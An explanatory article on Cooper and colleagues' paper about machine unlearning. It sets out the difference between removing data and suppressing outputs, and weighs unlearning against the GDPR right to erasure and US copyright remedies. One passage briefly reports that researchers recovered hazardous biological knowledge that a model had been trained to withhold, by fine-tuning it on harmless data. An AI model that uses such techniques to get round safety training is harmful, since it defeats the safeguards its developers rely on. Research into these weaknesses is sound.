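# Nicole Mitchell and co-authors on machine unlearning, privacy law and copyright

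## The paper, its authors and the two goals called unlearning

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning that began with efforts to remove the effect of chosen data from a trained model. The computer scientists Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. Most of the early work responded to privacy law, above all to Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people ask an organisation to delete their personal data. As generative AI (models that produce text or images) spread, researchers began to use the term for another goal, stopping a model from producing chosen content, such as a private person's address or a picture of Spiderman.

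In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues distinguished two goals that lawmakers, judges and engineers may have in mind when they say "unlearning". Nicole Mitchell, a researcher at Google, was one of the paper's 35 authors. Removal means taking examples out of the training data to obtain a model that never learned from them. Suppression means making content less likely to reach users, without guaranteeing that the model lacks the information. Mitchell and her co-authors argued that these goals differ in kind and that a method that achieves one often fails at the other.

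The confusion matters partly because the field has grown fast. The authors searched a large archive of preprints on 4 December 2024 and found 810 papers on unlearning, 428 of them from that year. At least 106 mentioned the GDPR or the "right to be forgotten" in their abstracts.

### How the paper came about

The collaboration began with conversations among the organisers of GenLaw DC, a workshop in Washington on how to evaluate generative AI. The group took early drafts to another workshop on AI and law in 2024 and posted the first full version on 9 December of that year. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) then published a revised version, with the same main title, as a position paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They posted an extended text on 31 October 2025. The revision has 37 authors and lists five mismatches between what people want from unlearning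 and what the methods deliver, one more than the 2024 version.

Most of the authors are computer scientists, but several teach law: James Grimmelmann at Cornell, Mark Lemley and Daniel Ho at Stanford, and Amy Cyphert at West Virginia University. Grimmelmann has also written with the paper's first author, A. Feder Cooper, about copies of training data inside models. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, was thanked in the acknowledgements of the 2024 version and became an author on the revision. The other new author was Kevin Klyman.

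Mitchell was neither the first author nor a project lead, and the paper doesn't attribute any part of the argument to her specifically. Most of the publications on Google Research's page *Nicole Mitchell* are about federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without collecting their raw data in one place. She also co-authored a paper on unlearning, *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025), an experimental study of how to rid image classifiers of corrupted training data.

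### Why a model is not a database

A company can look up one customer's record in a database and delete it, but a trained model has no separate record to delete. During training, an algorithm runs through the examples and gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. One example may change many parameters, and each parameter reflects many examples, so in general nobody can identify the numbers that hold a particular person's details.

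The training dataset, by contrast, does behave like a database. If it contains the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", an engineer can find and remove the sentence before training starts. Cooper and colleagues use the term "observed information" for data explicitly presented to the model during training. It can be a whole example, a set of examples (everything that mentions Susan) or part of an example (just the number).

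Models also yield latent information, which no training example contains. Suppose the training data state that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a birthday party this Thursday and that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model can then infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Latent information need not be true, since Carlos might join the party by video call. The authors place what they call higher-order concepts, such as basketball, Cubism or mathematical reasoning, at the far end of the same scale. A model builds these concepts from a mass of observed and latent information. The authors admit that the line between latent information and a higher-order concept is somewhat arbitrary, but little in the argument depends on where it falls.

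### How removal works

The simplest method is to retrain from scratch. The developer deletes Susan's sentence from the dataset, discards the old model and trains a new one on the remaining data. The deleted sentence therefore cannot have shaped the new model's parameters. Researchers call this the "gold standard" of unlearning. Cooper and colleagues keep the term in quotation marks because the guarantee covers only observed information. Retraining today's largest models is often prohibitively expensive.

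Structural removal gives the same guarantee for less money, if the developer plans for it. In a well-known design, the developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their answers. When a deletion request arrives, the developer retrains only the model trained on that data. Many researchers call this exact unlearning. Cooper and colleagues avoid the name because readers could think the method exactly removes anything, including latent information. Developers cannot apply the method to a model already trained in the ordinary way, such as Meta's Llama 3, and it remains expensive at that scale.

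Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and changes its parameters so that it resembles a retrained one. Eleni Triantafillou, another co-author of the 2024 paper, has since explained the usual definition with a different group, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. Chance plays a part in training, for instance in the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. The definition therefore compares probabilities. For every set R of possible parameter values, it requires that

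Pr[retrained model falls in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model falls in R] + δ

and that the same inequality hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearned model is statistically identical to one that never saw the data. Larger values allow a wider gap. The proofs rest on assumptions that practical systems do not always meet, and a method may then still work reasonably well but without its guarantee.

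The standard here is the retrained model, whatever that model can do. If a model trained without Susan's sentence would still complete it correctly, a perfectly unlearned model should complete it too.

### How suppression works

Most of what researchers now call unlearning in generative AI instead leaves the data in the training set and tries to control the model's outputs.

One family of methods trains the model further. A simple version reverses the usual training step on the unwanted text, making that text less probable. But when one sentence becomes less probable, others must become more probable, and some of those may be paraphrases. Triantafillou and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Li and co-workers (2025), in which models stopped producing the target text but still produced reworded versions with the unwanted content intact. Other methods in the family use reinforcement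 learning or edit particular facts. All of them take far less computation than retraining and can target latent as well as observed information, but none can guarantee that the content will never appear.

Output filters block forbidden answers without changing the model. The filter, often a smaller model, checks each answer before the user sees it. Developers can screen the user's prompt in the same way, or add hidden instructions to every prompt telling the model what to avoid. Filters sometimes block acceptable answers and let forbidden ones through. Awkwardly, a filter that blocks Susan's number also needs some record of the number to compare against. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, the filters are not included, so whoever runs the model has to add their own.

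Cooper and colleagues doubt that suppression has much to do with unlearning. They think it is closer to alignment, the training by which developers shape how a model behaves. Others have proposed new vocabularies, which conflict. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified set of data, judged against retraining, and would call the rest suppression, editing and so on. They object that benchmarks reward models for staying silent when nobody has checked whether they match retrained ones. Triantafillou and colleagues call this kind of deletion "untraining". They keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour using a few representative examples, where the goal is a model that never trained on any instance of it. Both proposals judge unlearning against retraining, so an output filter would not count as unlearning under either.

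### The mismatches

The first mismatch in the 2024 version is that suppressing information does not replace removing it. If a developer trains a model on Susan's number and then trains it not to reveal the number, the number may still be recoverable from the parameters, and an unusual prompt may bring it out. In their discussion of safety, the authors cite researchers who taught a model to withhold hazardous biological knowledge and then recovered it by further training on unrelated, harmless material. How much this matters depends on what the law requires. A filter alone might satisfy a rule that only keeps a record from users, but no filter could satisfy a statute under which the record must never enter training. The technical point is hard to dispute, and the main disagreement is over which kind of rule the law contains.

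Removal does not guarantee suppression either. If a developer deletes every example that contains Susan's phone number and retrains from scratch, the new model will still have learned what phone numbers look like and could produce hers.

A measure that Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work helps estimate how likely that is. The memorization score of a training example is the probability that a model trained with the example predicts it correctly, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. A photograph of a cat with the label "chair" scores high, because no model would give that answer unless it had seen the example. A typical cat photograph with the right label scores close to zero, because a model can learn the label from other cat photographs, so deleting this one changes almost nothing. An arbitrary ten-digit number is much more like the mislabelled photograph,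 so in practice removal would probably work well for Susan's number if the developer found every copy. Mitchell and co-authors say only that removal cannot *assure* the result. Their point applies more strongly to information that follows from common patterns.

Finding every copy is itself difficult because someone has to decide what to delete. A narrow choice leaves related material behind, while a broad one unintentionally removes other knowledge. This would happen if a developer tried to prevent pictures of Spiderman by deleting everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue.

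The experiments that Mitchell co-authored measured the narrow case, though in image classifiers and not generative models. Schoepf and colleagues corrupted part of a training set by giving random images wrong labels, swapping labels between two classes, or stamping a visual trigger on images and labelling them all as the same class. They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images to unlearn. Retraining without the known bad images works when the developer has found all of them. It failed when some were still undiscovered, most abruptly with the trigger, because a model can learn the trigger from a few stamped images. The group's own method adds new neurons to the network, steers the corruption into them and then switches them off. It was the only one that worked across the whole range of tests. The images were small and had correct labels to restore, so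 this success is weak evidence that the method would work on chatbots. The failure of retraining is more likely to apply to chatbots, since retraining can only leave out data that someone has found.

The third mismatch is between a model and its outputs. Researchers usually judge an unlearning method by prompting the model and checking that the unwanted content no longer appears. This tests some of the outputs but gives only indirect evidence about the parameters. Removing the content from the training data also doesn't guarantee that it will stay out of the outputs, as Cooper and colleagues illustrate with a person they call p0.

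Suppose the developer removes p0's data from the training set and retrains the model from scratch. The dataset still contains examples about other people, p1 to pn, who resemble p0 by some measure. A user types in some facts about p0, perhaps public ones such as an address and demographic details, and asks about p0's health. The model applies what it learned from the similar people to these details, and its answer reveals p0's health status even though the developer did everything that removal requires. To block the inference by removal, the developer would also have to delete the data of p1 to pn, which goes well beyond p0's request. Ilia Shumailov, another of the paper's authors, and his colleagues use the term "ununlearning" for a closely related problem, in which the prompt reintroduces knowledge that a developer has removed.

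By the standard definition the removal succeeded completely, since p0's data have no influence on the new model, and a statistician with the other people's records could draw the same inference. Cooper and colleagues do not really deny this, but they claim that in some contexts the information about p0 has arguably not been unlearned "in a meaningful way", which seems right as far as it goes. Retraining is enough if p0 objected to the use of the data in training without consent, but if p0 wanted the health status to stay private, the developer would need suppression too. The inference could harm p0 even if it were wrong.

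Lastly, a model is distinct from what people do with its outputs. The authors draw a comparison with a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, where the score is separate from a magistrate's decision about bail. Unlearning can change a model's parameters and outputs, but it can't control what someone later does with an answer that looked harmless.

### Four questions

Cooper and colleagues end the 2024 version with four questions to ask about any legal or policy demand, and the answers vary with the demand. They think removal is sometimes necessary but often irrelevant. When the concern is a model's outputs, they consider suppression necessary but expect it to be imperfect. The table gives their examples for privacy and copyright.

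| Question | Yes, or perhaps | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is removal necessary? | Yes for intimate images shared without consent, where the law forbids training on them | Personal data that a developer may process in some jurisdictions but not in others |
| Is removal sufficient? | Perhaps for some requests to delete personal data | Sexual deepfakes of real people, which a model can produce from latent information and a user's prompt |
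| Is suppression necessary? | Yes for outputs that resemble real personal data or copyrighted images of Spiderman | A complaint that a company trained on personal data without consent, where outputs may not matter |
| Is suppression sufficient? | Perhaps in copyright cases, if courts accept the tests that developers run on these methods | Harmful uses of outputs that are innocuous in themselves |

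## Whether unlearning can satisfy a request to erase personal data

Article 17 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right, on certain grounds, to have a controller erase personal data about them "without undue delay". A controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, such as a company that trains a model. A person can demand erasure if the controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose, if the person withdraws consent and the controller has no other legal basis, or if the person objects and the controller has no overriding reason to continue. If the objection is to direct marketing, the controller cannot rely on an overriding reason. The article also covers data that the controller processed unlawfully, must erase under another law, or collected from children through online services.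 Someone whose posts a developer copied from the web usually never gave consent, so they would normally have to object or show that the copying was unlawful.

A controller may refuse erasure to the extent that it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, or legal claims. It may also refuse if erasure would probably prevent or seriously impair public-interest archiving, scientific or historical research, or statistics. Article 17 has no exception for information that is already public, although Cooper and colleagues cite it for a list of exceptions that includes one. This matters because developers take so much of their training data from the open web. Article 17 also has no exception for cost. It mentions cost only when it requires a controller that has made the data public to take reasonable steps, given the available technology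 and the expense, to tell other controllers about the request.

Article 17 of the GDPR doesn't mention trained models, but machine-learning researchers often take it to cover both a person's examples in the training set and the model that learned from them. Of the 810 papers that Cooper and colleagues counted, 106 (about 13%) mention the GDPR or the right to be forgotten in their abstracts, and all 106 date from 2020 or later. The real share must be higher, since the search covered only abstracts. But a mention shows only that privacy law motivated a paper, not that the researchers had looked into whether Article 17 applies to models. Cooper and colleagues call that reading "still very much up for debate". The answer depends partly on whether a model contains personal data, which the European Data Protection Board addressed in its Opinion 28/2024.

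### The case for unlearning

If the right to erasure does apply to the model, the controller has to act on it, and the obvious options are bad. Deleting the model would throw away everything it learned from thousands or millions of other people, and Cooper and colleagues think that requiring this for one person's request would stretch Article 17 too far. Retraining from scratch keeps the other people's data but is expensive, and many thousands of people might ask for erasure. Unlearning is meant to remove one person's influence and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

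Unlearning can also take much less computation than retraining. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026), in *Forget Me Not?*, an article in a Columbia law review, collect some figures from the technical literature. One design that splits the model into parts could forget data using about 0.3% of the computation needed for full retraining, with a slight loss of accuracy. In another experiment, researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model to forget the Harry Potter books in roughly one hour on a single graphics processor, compared with 184,000 processor-hours for the original training.

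Speed matters because the law sets deadlines. Under the GDPR, a controller has one month to tell a person what it has done about a request, and it can extend this by two months for complex cases. Cooper and colleagues mistakenly give California's deadline as 45 business days, extendable to 90. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in the copy published by the software vendor Proteus-Cyber, allows 45 days from receipt of the request and one 45-day extension, without specifying business days. A later amendment probably doesn't explain the error, because the 2020 version on the legal website Justia sets the same period for requests to disclose data. Cooper and colleagues may have been thinking of a different rule, which gives a business 10 business days to confirm that it has received a request, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The correction shortens the longest possible wait from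 18 weeks to about 13, which strengthens the argument for a method faster than retraining.

California's rules are more lenient about effort. The state's regulations, as they appear in Greenberg Traurig's *CCPA Regulations*, use the term "disproportionate effort" when the time or resources needed to respond to a request would significantly outweigh the foreseeable impact on the consumer. A developer could argue that retraining a large model for one person fits this definition. The text of Article 17 has no similar wording.

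The figures above come from two different methods, so they do not show that any single method has all of these advantages. If one does, the case for unlearning is good. The 0.3% applies to a model that its developer split into parts before training. The Harry Potter experiment used further training on a finished model, which does not guarantee that the information has gone. A developer that trained its model in the ordinary way can have the low cost or the guarantee, but neither experiment shows how to get both.

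### Deleting the training data

Cooper and colleagues separate three aims that a privacy request may have: deleting data from the training set, suppressing outputs that resemble the data, and suppressing inferences about the person. They think unlearning can help with each, but which method would be adequate depends on the person's complaint.

If someone objects that a company trained a model on their photographs without consent, retraining without the photographs is enough to resolve the complaint, as in the earlier example of p0. The new model might still allow inferences about the person, but those inferences would come from data the company was entitled to use. If the person instead fears that the model will reveal something about them, deleting the data may achieve little.

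A company can remove a record from its dataset this week, but that does not change the model already in use. The record's influence is absent only from the next model trained from scratch on that dataset. Some researchers have suggested that developers collect deletion requests and retrain every few months or once a year. This spreads the cost of retraining over many people, but a person who asks just after a training run could wait most of a year. Hutson and colleagues doubt that the law allows such a delay for ordinary data, and they want policymakers to say whether it does for models.

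All of this assumes that the developer can find the data. Existing deletion laws mostly suit companies that file information under a customer's account. Training sets are not organised by person, and someone's name, face or address may appear in any of billions of documents and images. To find every picture of one person, a developer would need facial recognition software, which makes mistakes and is expensive to run on that scale. The search would also involve analysing the faces of everyone else in the collection, which could intrude on their privacy.

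Even with perfect software, someone must decide what counts as the person's data. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a request should cover only pictures of the person alone, or also family photographs and pictures where the person is in the background. A narrow rule leaves identifiable images in the training set, while a broad one deletes pictures of relatives who didn't ask for that and might object. In some cases a developer could blur one face and keep the rest. This seems a sensible compromise, but the developer still has to find the picture and decide whether the blurred figure in a family group is still identifiable.

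Unlearning can expose the person who asked for it. Hutson and colleagues describe work by Chen and co-workers (2021), who compared a model's predictions before and after unlearning. The differences could reveal that a particular person's record had been in the training data and was later removed. In some cases this attack was more reliable than one on the original model alone. An attacker needs access to both versions, so the danger is greatest when a developer publishes its models or updates them after single requests. Batching requests also helps, since it should be harder to pick out one person from an update that covers many.

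### Suppressing outputs and inferences

Suppression can catch data that deletion misses, such as an overlooked copy of Susan's phone number. But the filter needs a stored copy of the number to compare against, even though Susan asked the company to erase it. Facebook had the same problem before generative AI, when it tried to stop intimate images from spreading without consent. It asked people to upload those images to another Facebook tool so that it could recognise and remove them.

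A developer can lessen the problem by storing a hash, a scrambled fingerprint of the number. This works for exact matches, but the filter can't detect a sentence that describes Susan in other words unless it has some usable information about her. Keeping the record is also legally awkward. The company might argue that it does so to comply with a legal obligation, which is one of the exceptions in Article 17, but the obligation is to erase the record. The argument would be easier if Susan had asked the company to block the number and agreed that it could keep a copy to do so.

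Cooper and colleagues distinguish inferences that a system has saved from those it could make. If a system works out that a person is probably diabetic and saves this in a profile, it has created a new record, which the company can delete like any other. California's privacy regulators already treat an inference as personal information when a business uses it to build a profile of a consumer. If a model is merely able to work out the diagnosis when a user supplies enough facts, there is no record to delete, and Cooper and colleagues think suppression is more suitable.

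Filters are difficult to use against inferences about a person. A developer can write a filter for Susan's number, but nobody can list in advance every conclusion that a model might draw about her from facts in a prompt. The developer would have to block a whole type of answer, such as any guess about the health of a named private person. This would protect people who never made a request, but it would also stop a user from getting help with a relative's symptoms unless the filter could distinguish the two situations.

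### How far Google v CNIL carries over

Of the available techniques, Cooper and colleagues think output suppression "most closely resembles" the right to be forgotten. Their main legal authority for treating suppression as a way to satisfy that right is a ruling by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU).

When Google granted a request to remove links from the results for a person's name, it refused to remove them from every national version of its search engine. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined it €100,000. In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019), the CJEU held that EU law did not require removal from all versions (Rucz, 2019, *Territorial scope of the "right to erasure" limited to the EU*). Google had to remove the links from the versions for EU member states and, where necessary, take measures to prevent or "seriously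 discourage" people searching from the EU from reaching them another way. The duty to remove links at all came from an earlier judgment, *Google Spain* (2014).

The ruling does give the argument some support. The Court accepted that a company could satisfy a right to erasure by hiding links to pages that stayed online, and that the hiding might be imperfect.

The pages stayed online because they belonged to someone else. Google did not write the newspaper article that the person wanted forgotten, and the newspaper might have had a good free-expression defence for keeping it. The person could only ask Google to stop linking to the article in searches for their name. By contrast, a developer that copied the article into a training set holds its own copy and can delete it. The Court was deciding where in the world a search engine had to hide links, so we can infer little from its ruling about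 whether a developer may keep training data that users can't see. The phrase "seriously discourage" concerned people in Europe who might switch to a foreign version of the search engine, and it would be a stretch to treat it as a general standard for filters that sometimes fail.

The comparison to a search engine works better for a company that did not collect the data. A business that runs a chatbot on another company's model, or whose chatbot searches the live web, controls what users see but not the original material.

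The wording of the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced also counts slightly against the analogy. The directive gave people a right to the "rectification, erasure or blocking" of data, as appropriate, whereas Article 17 of the GDPR grants only erasure. Because legislators once listed blocking as a separate remedy, it is harder to argue that a controller erases data just by blocking access to it.

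### Unlearning as a partial remedy

Hutson and colleagues rely on much of Cooper and colleagues' work but disagree with them about suppression. They think filters and refusal training only mask personal data and cannot fulfil a duty to erase by themselves. Strict erasure would require removing the data and their influence, so that the model behaves as though it had never processed them. They think only structural removal, or a method with a comparable mathematical guarantee, gives a defensible assurance to a regulator who takes the right to erasure literally.

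Mitchell and co-authors nevertheless see a use for the weaker methods. They propose treating unlearning as a partial remedy and matching it to the seriousness of the harm or violation. A developer would use strict removal for legally significant requests, further training to correct narrow problems, and filters to stop the information from resurfacing. It would also limit the personal data it collects and might train with differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise so that no single record can change the model much. This reduces how much information about each person might later need removing, though it doesn't remove any itself. Most of their detailed proposals are for US enforcement. For example, a settlement could require a company to remove someone's data from a model if that is feasible and to delete the model if it isn't, which would give companies a reason to build models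 from which data can be removed.

This is a sensible way to organise the options, and it fits the technical evidence better than a search for one adequate method. Filters work well enough against ordinary users, but once somebody has a copy of the parameters, only strict removal helps. Hutson and colleagues recognise that layering may lead companies to think they can collect whatever they like and unlearn it later. A company that trained on data unlawfully may keep some of the commercial benefit even after it removes the data.

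Checking a deletion is harder than the proposal suggests. Hutson and colleagues recommend designs in which a deletion always produces the same new parameters, because an auditor can then repeat the deletion and compare the results. Elsewhere they warn that an attacker with two versions of such a model can compare them to find out whose data the developer deleted. Adding randomness protects the person but complicates the audit. A regulator could avoid this problem by inspecting the company's records in private, but the person who made the request would then have to trust the regulator's findings.

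They also do not settle what counts as successful unlearning. They write that a model equivalent to one trained without a person's data would satisfy both the letter and the spirit of the right to erasure, but elsewhere warn that such a model may still contain traces that identify the person. Any such traces must come from other data, perhaps a copy that the developer missed or the records of similar people. Under Cooper and colleagues' distinction, a missed copy means that the developer has not finished deleting, while inferences from other people's records are a reason for suppression.

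Hutson and colleagues wrote in 2026 that data protection authorities had not yet given definitive guidance on how thorough the forgetting must be. They think authorities might accept a reasonable effort with the best available methods, even if a remote chance of disclosure remained. They expect authorities to be much less tolerant of a model that still gives out a person's exact home address after its developer claims to have erased it. Testing whether a model discloses personal data would suit people who worry about exposure, but it would do little for someone who objected to the training itself, because a model can pass while keeping everything it learned from their data.

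## Whether unlearning can remedy copyright infringement

US copyright protects original works that an author has fixed in some lasting form, such as a drawing or a paragraph of writing. A work needs only modest creativity to qualify. Copyright covers the author's expression, but anyone can use the facts and ideas. The owner has the exclusive right to copy the work and to prepare derivative works, such as translations and film versions. If a later work isn't an exact copy, courts ask whether its expression is "substantially similar" to the original's. Another author can write about a teenager with a spider's powers, since that is an idea, but can't closely copy Spider-Man's costume and dialogue. Some copying is lawful because it is fair use, which courts decide case by case. They consider, among other things, whether the new use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it has a different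 purpose or character, and how it affects the market for the original.

A developer may copy a protected work when it builds a training set, when it trains the model, and when the model produces something substantially similar. Cooper and colleagues think courts are more likely to excuse copying in training than in outputs. In the closest earlier cases, courts held that making intermediate copies to produce something new was fair use. An output that closely resembles the original is harder to defend unless it parodies or comments on it.

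The first US appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a partial judgment against Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, according to Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Ross had built its search tool with material derived from the headnotes (short summaries of points of law) in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect to test its reasoning in such cases soon. Whether training itself is unlawful affects the choice of remedy. If it is, the owner of a work may want it removed from the model, but if only the output is unlawful, stopping the output may be enough.

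### The case for unlearning

Unlearning is most appealing when someone complains about a single work. Online services in the US already take down infringing uploads when the copyright owner sends them a notice. A developer can't delete a drawing from a model in the same way, but a good unlearning method would let the developer stop the model from reproducing it and leave everything else intact.

Unlearning could also give courts a less drastic option than destroying the model. Samuelson (2024), in *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases*, counted 16 copyright lawsuits against developers of generative AI, four of which explicitly asked for model destruction. The New York Times made the broadest request, asking the court to destroy all GPT and other large language models that incorporate its works, along with the training sets. As in privacy cases, destruction would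 discard everything the models learned from other people's material.

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, considers model deletion seriously flawed but notes that its proponents expect it to improve deterrence and control of continuing harm. Unlearning could provide some of that control at a much lower cost, since the model would stop producing the copied work. It would probably deter less, since developers could still copy first and unlearn later.

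### Suppressing similar outputs

To suppress infringing outputs, a developer must be able to recognise them. Software can compare two texts word for word, but no program can measure substantial similarity, and the tests that courts commonly use are subjective. The unlearning paper relies on an argument that three of its co-authors, Katherine Lee, Cooper and James Grimmelmann, made in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), that no "simple formula" applies across different works and genres. For example, a colour scheme might matter in one picture but not in another. A method that stops a model from imitating one drawing of Mickey Mouse might therefore miss imitations of another, let alone of other Disney characters.

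This is a strong objection to any promise of full compliance, but a weaker one to suppression in general. A filter can find near-exact copies of song lyrics by matching text, but the looser the copying, the harder it is to detect. For example, *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a study of infringement under EU law, used a further-training method called NPO to make language models forget text they had memorized. Exact matches fell to zero, and other measures of overlap fell to levels typical of substantial paraphrase, but the outputs still resembled the originals in narrative structure and world-building.

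It is uncertain whether the remaining similarity would infringe, because a plot or setting can be an unprotected idea or protected expression, depending on how detailed it is. The researchers also note that a model which now paraphrases where it once quoted may have lost a possible defence while keeping some of the similarity, because EU law can permit quotations that are proportionate and properly attributed.

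A filter for Spiderman was probably trained on pictures of him, so it has the same drawback as a filter for Susan's phone number. The drawback seems less serious in copyright than in privacy. The filter does not display pictures to anyone, so the developer can reasonably argue that training it is fair use. Cooper and colleagues also mention internal copies among the kinds of copying that copyright does not always forbid.

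Their objection that filters are too broad is harder to answer. A filter that blocks everything resembling Spiderman will also block parodies of him, which may be fair use, and perhaps other superheroes in red and blue. A more precise filter would need information about how the user plans to use the picture, which generative AI systems usually lack. The authors think that even someone who generates a close copy of Mickey Mouse is unlikely to be liable if they keep it private. A company doesn't break copyright law by blocking too much, and it may prefer doing so to facing a lawsuit. But a judge who orders a filter would have to consider the users who lose lawful outputs.

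### Removing works from the training data

Removing a particular work from the training data is more precise than filtering, but it too can go beyond what copyright requires. A model that never learned from a novel will probably be worse at parodying or criticising it, and the law may permit both. No unlearning method can distinguish these uses from superseding ones, which replace the original in its market, as a free PDF might replace a printed textbook. Cooper and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect a technical method to make this distinction when courts themselves struggle to make it.

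Removing works from the training data can also fail to stop infringing outputs. The authors' best example is CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a picture on certain conditions. The training set contains no unlicensed copies of Disney's images of Mickey Mouse, so the authors treat the model as equivalent to one retrained from scratch without them. Yet in response to the prompt "Mickey Mouse", it generated a figure that a court could find substantially similar to him. The model had learned what he looks like from people's own photographs, such as those taken at Disney World. The photographers could license their photographs but did not own the character in them.

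This is good evidence that deleting a company's own images is not enough. It is weaker evidence that a model can reproduce a character absent from its training data, because the photographs used to train CommonCanvas included Mickey Mouse. A developer could try to find and delete those photographs as well, but would lose many harmless pictures of families and theme parks, and would then have to deal with costumes, toys and fan art. An obscure drawing that nobody has photographed or imitated would be much easier to remove.

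### Retraining as evidence of copying

A company might also use retraining to defend itself in court. To prove infringement, a plaintiff such as an illustrator has to show that the defendant copied the work, since independently creating a similar work is not infringement. Suppose a model produces a picture much like the illustrator's. The company retrains the model from scratch without the illustrator's picture, enters the same prompt and gets a similar result. It then argues that the illustrator's picture cannot have caused the original output, because the retrained model produced a similar one without it.

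Cooper and colleagues call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect". The company has shown only that the model didn't need one particular file. The training data may still contain other copies of the picture and works derived from it, such as a fan's drawing or a photograph of a poster. Some of these may be lawful, but the second model can still learn the illustrator's expression from them. The same defence would be just as misleading from the makers of CommonCanvas, who could offer it without retraining because their training set never contained unlicensed Disney images. To make the argument sound, a company would have to show that nothing derived from the plaintiff's work remained, which is very hard with a large dataset.

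The illustrator could instead argue that if the retrained model produces something quite different, the missing picture must have caused the original output. Mitchell and co-authors find this "perhaps more convincing" but also flawed, because chance alone can make two models trained on the same data give very different outputs for one prompt. A single model can also do so under different settings. The change might therefore have nothing to do with the illustrator's picture. Someone would also have to judge whether the two sets of outputs differ in a way that matters for copyright, which brings back the problem of measuring similarity.

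An expert witness could reduce the effect of chance by training many models with the picture and many without it, then comparing how often each group produces something similar. The memorization score works in essentially this way. The test would not solve the problem of stray copies, which make the picture look less important than it was. A clear difference between the groups would therefore help the illustrator, but finding none would prove little for the company. Such a test would usually be too expensive for the largest models.

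### What a court can order

A copyright owner who wins can recover actual losses and the infringer's profits from the infringement. An owner who registered the work before the infringement began can instead choose statutory damages, which do not require proof of loss. Samuelson, who later became a co-author of the unlearning paper, gives the range as $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful. The statute's only guidance on the amount is that it should be "just", and the parties have a constitutional right to have a jury decide it.

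Anyone who removes or alters copyright notices and similar information in a way that assists infringement is liable for separate damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. In a suit over the coding assistant Copilot, the plaintiffs estimated these damages at more than $9 billion by assuming three violations for each of 1.2 million users at the minimum rate. Samuelson doubted that such claims would succeed.

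Samuelson also thought extremely large awards for training would be hard to justify. Developers took most of their data from the open internet, and the copyright owners' actual losses might be tiny. Plaintiffs reply that AI outputs may reduce demand for the originals. The sums some plaintiffs wanted could bankrupt most developers, except perhaps companies as large as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

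Unlearning cannot undo past copying, so it is no substitute for damages. It would fit better in an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it, or as an alternative to destruction. US law has long allowed courts to impound and destroy infringing items and the materials used to make them. Samuelson called the threat of model destruction "very real" for OpenAI and Microsoft but gave several reasons why a court might refuse:

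- A developer may infringe when it copies works for training without the finished model infringing, and courts had so far been unwilling to condemn a later product because of an unlawful earlier step.
- When a developer has released a model openly, as Stability AI did with its image generator Stable Diffusion, it cannot track down every copy.
- Destruction is discretionary, so a judge may consider the non-infringing material in the training set, the investment in the model and the effect on the public.

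Plaintiffs would have a stronger claim if judges decided that a model itself contains a copy of the work, according to The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026).

Samuelson expected an early answer from the Ross case, because Thomson Reuters had asked for the destruction of Ross's model and a trial was due in August 2024. But two years later the Third Circuit upheld a partial judgment on infringement and fair use, which left the question of destruction open. As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have ordered a developer to destroy a generative model for copyright infringement or to make one unlearn a work.

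### Guardrails in Concord and deleted files in Bartz

Two lawsuits against Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have led to agreements, one about lyrics and one about books. Neither requires Anthropic to remove anything from a trained model.

In October 2023 Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics. They sought a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. They wanted it to require Anthropic to maintain its guardrails against infringing outputs and to stop using unauthorized copies of their lyrics to train future models. The parties agreed on the guardrails in their *Stipulation and Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which Judge Eumi Lee approved on 2 January 2025.

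Anthropic agreed to keep the guardrails on its current models and to apply similar ones to the inputs and outputs of new models. It may change the guardrails as long as it does not "materially diminish" their effectiveness. If the publishers find that lyrics are getting through, they can notify Anthropic, which must then investigate and reply in writing, either explaining when and how it will fix the problem or stating clearly that it will not. The publishers can also ask the court to intervene.

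This arrangement didn't require a formula for substantial similarity, because the standard is how well the guardrails already worked, and the parties can argue about disputed outputs one at a time. The notices are a little like takedown requests. The agreement protected the publishers' rights against copies and adaptations of their lyrics in Claude's outputs while the case continued. It left the dispute over training open, and Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing.

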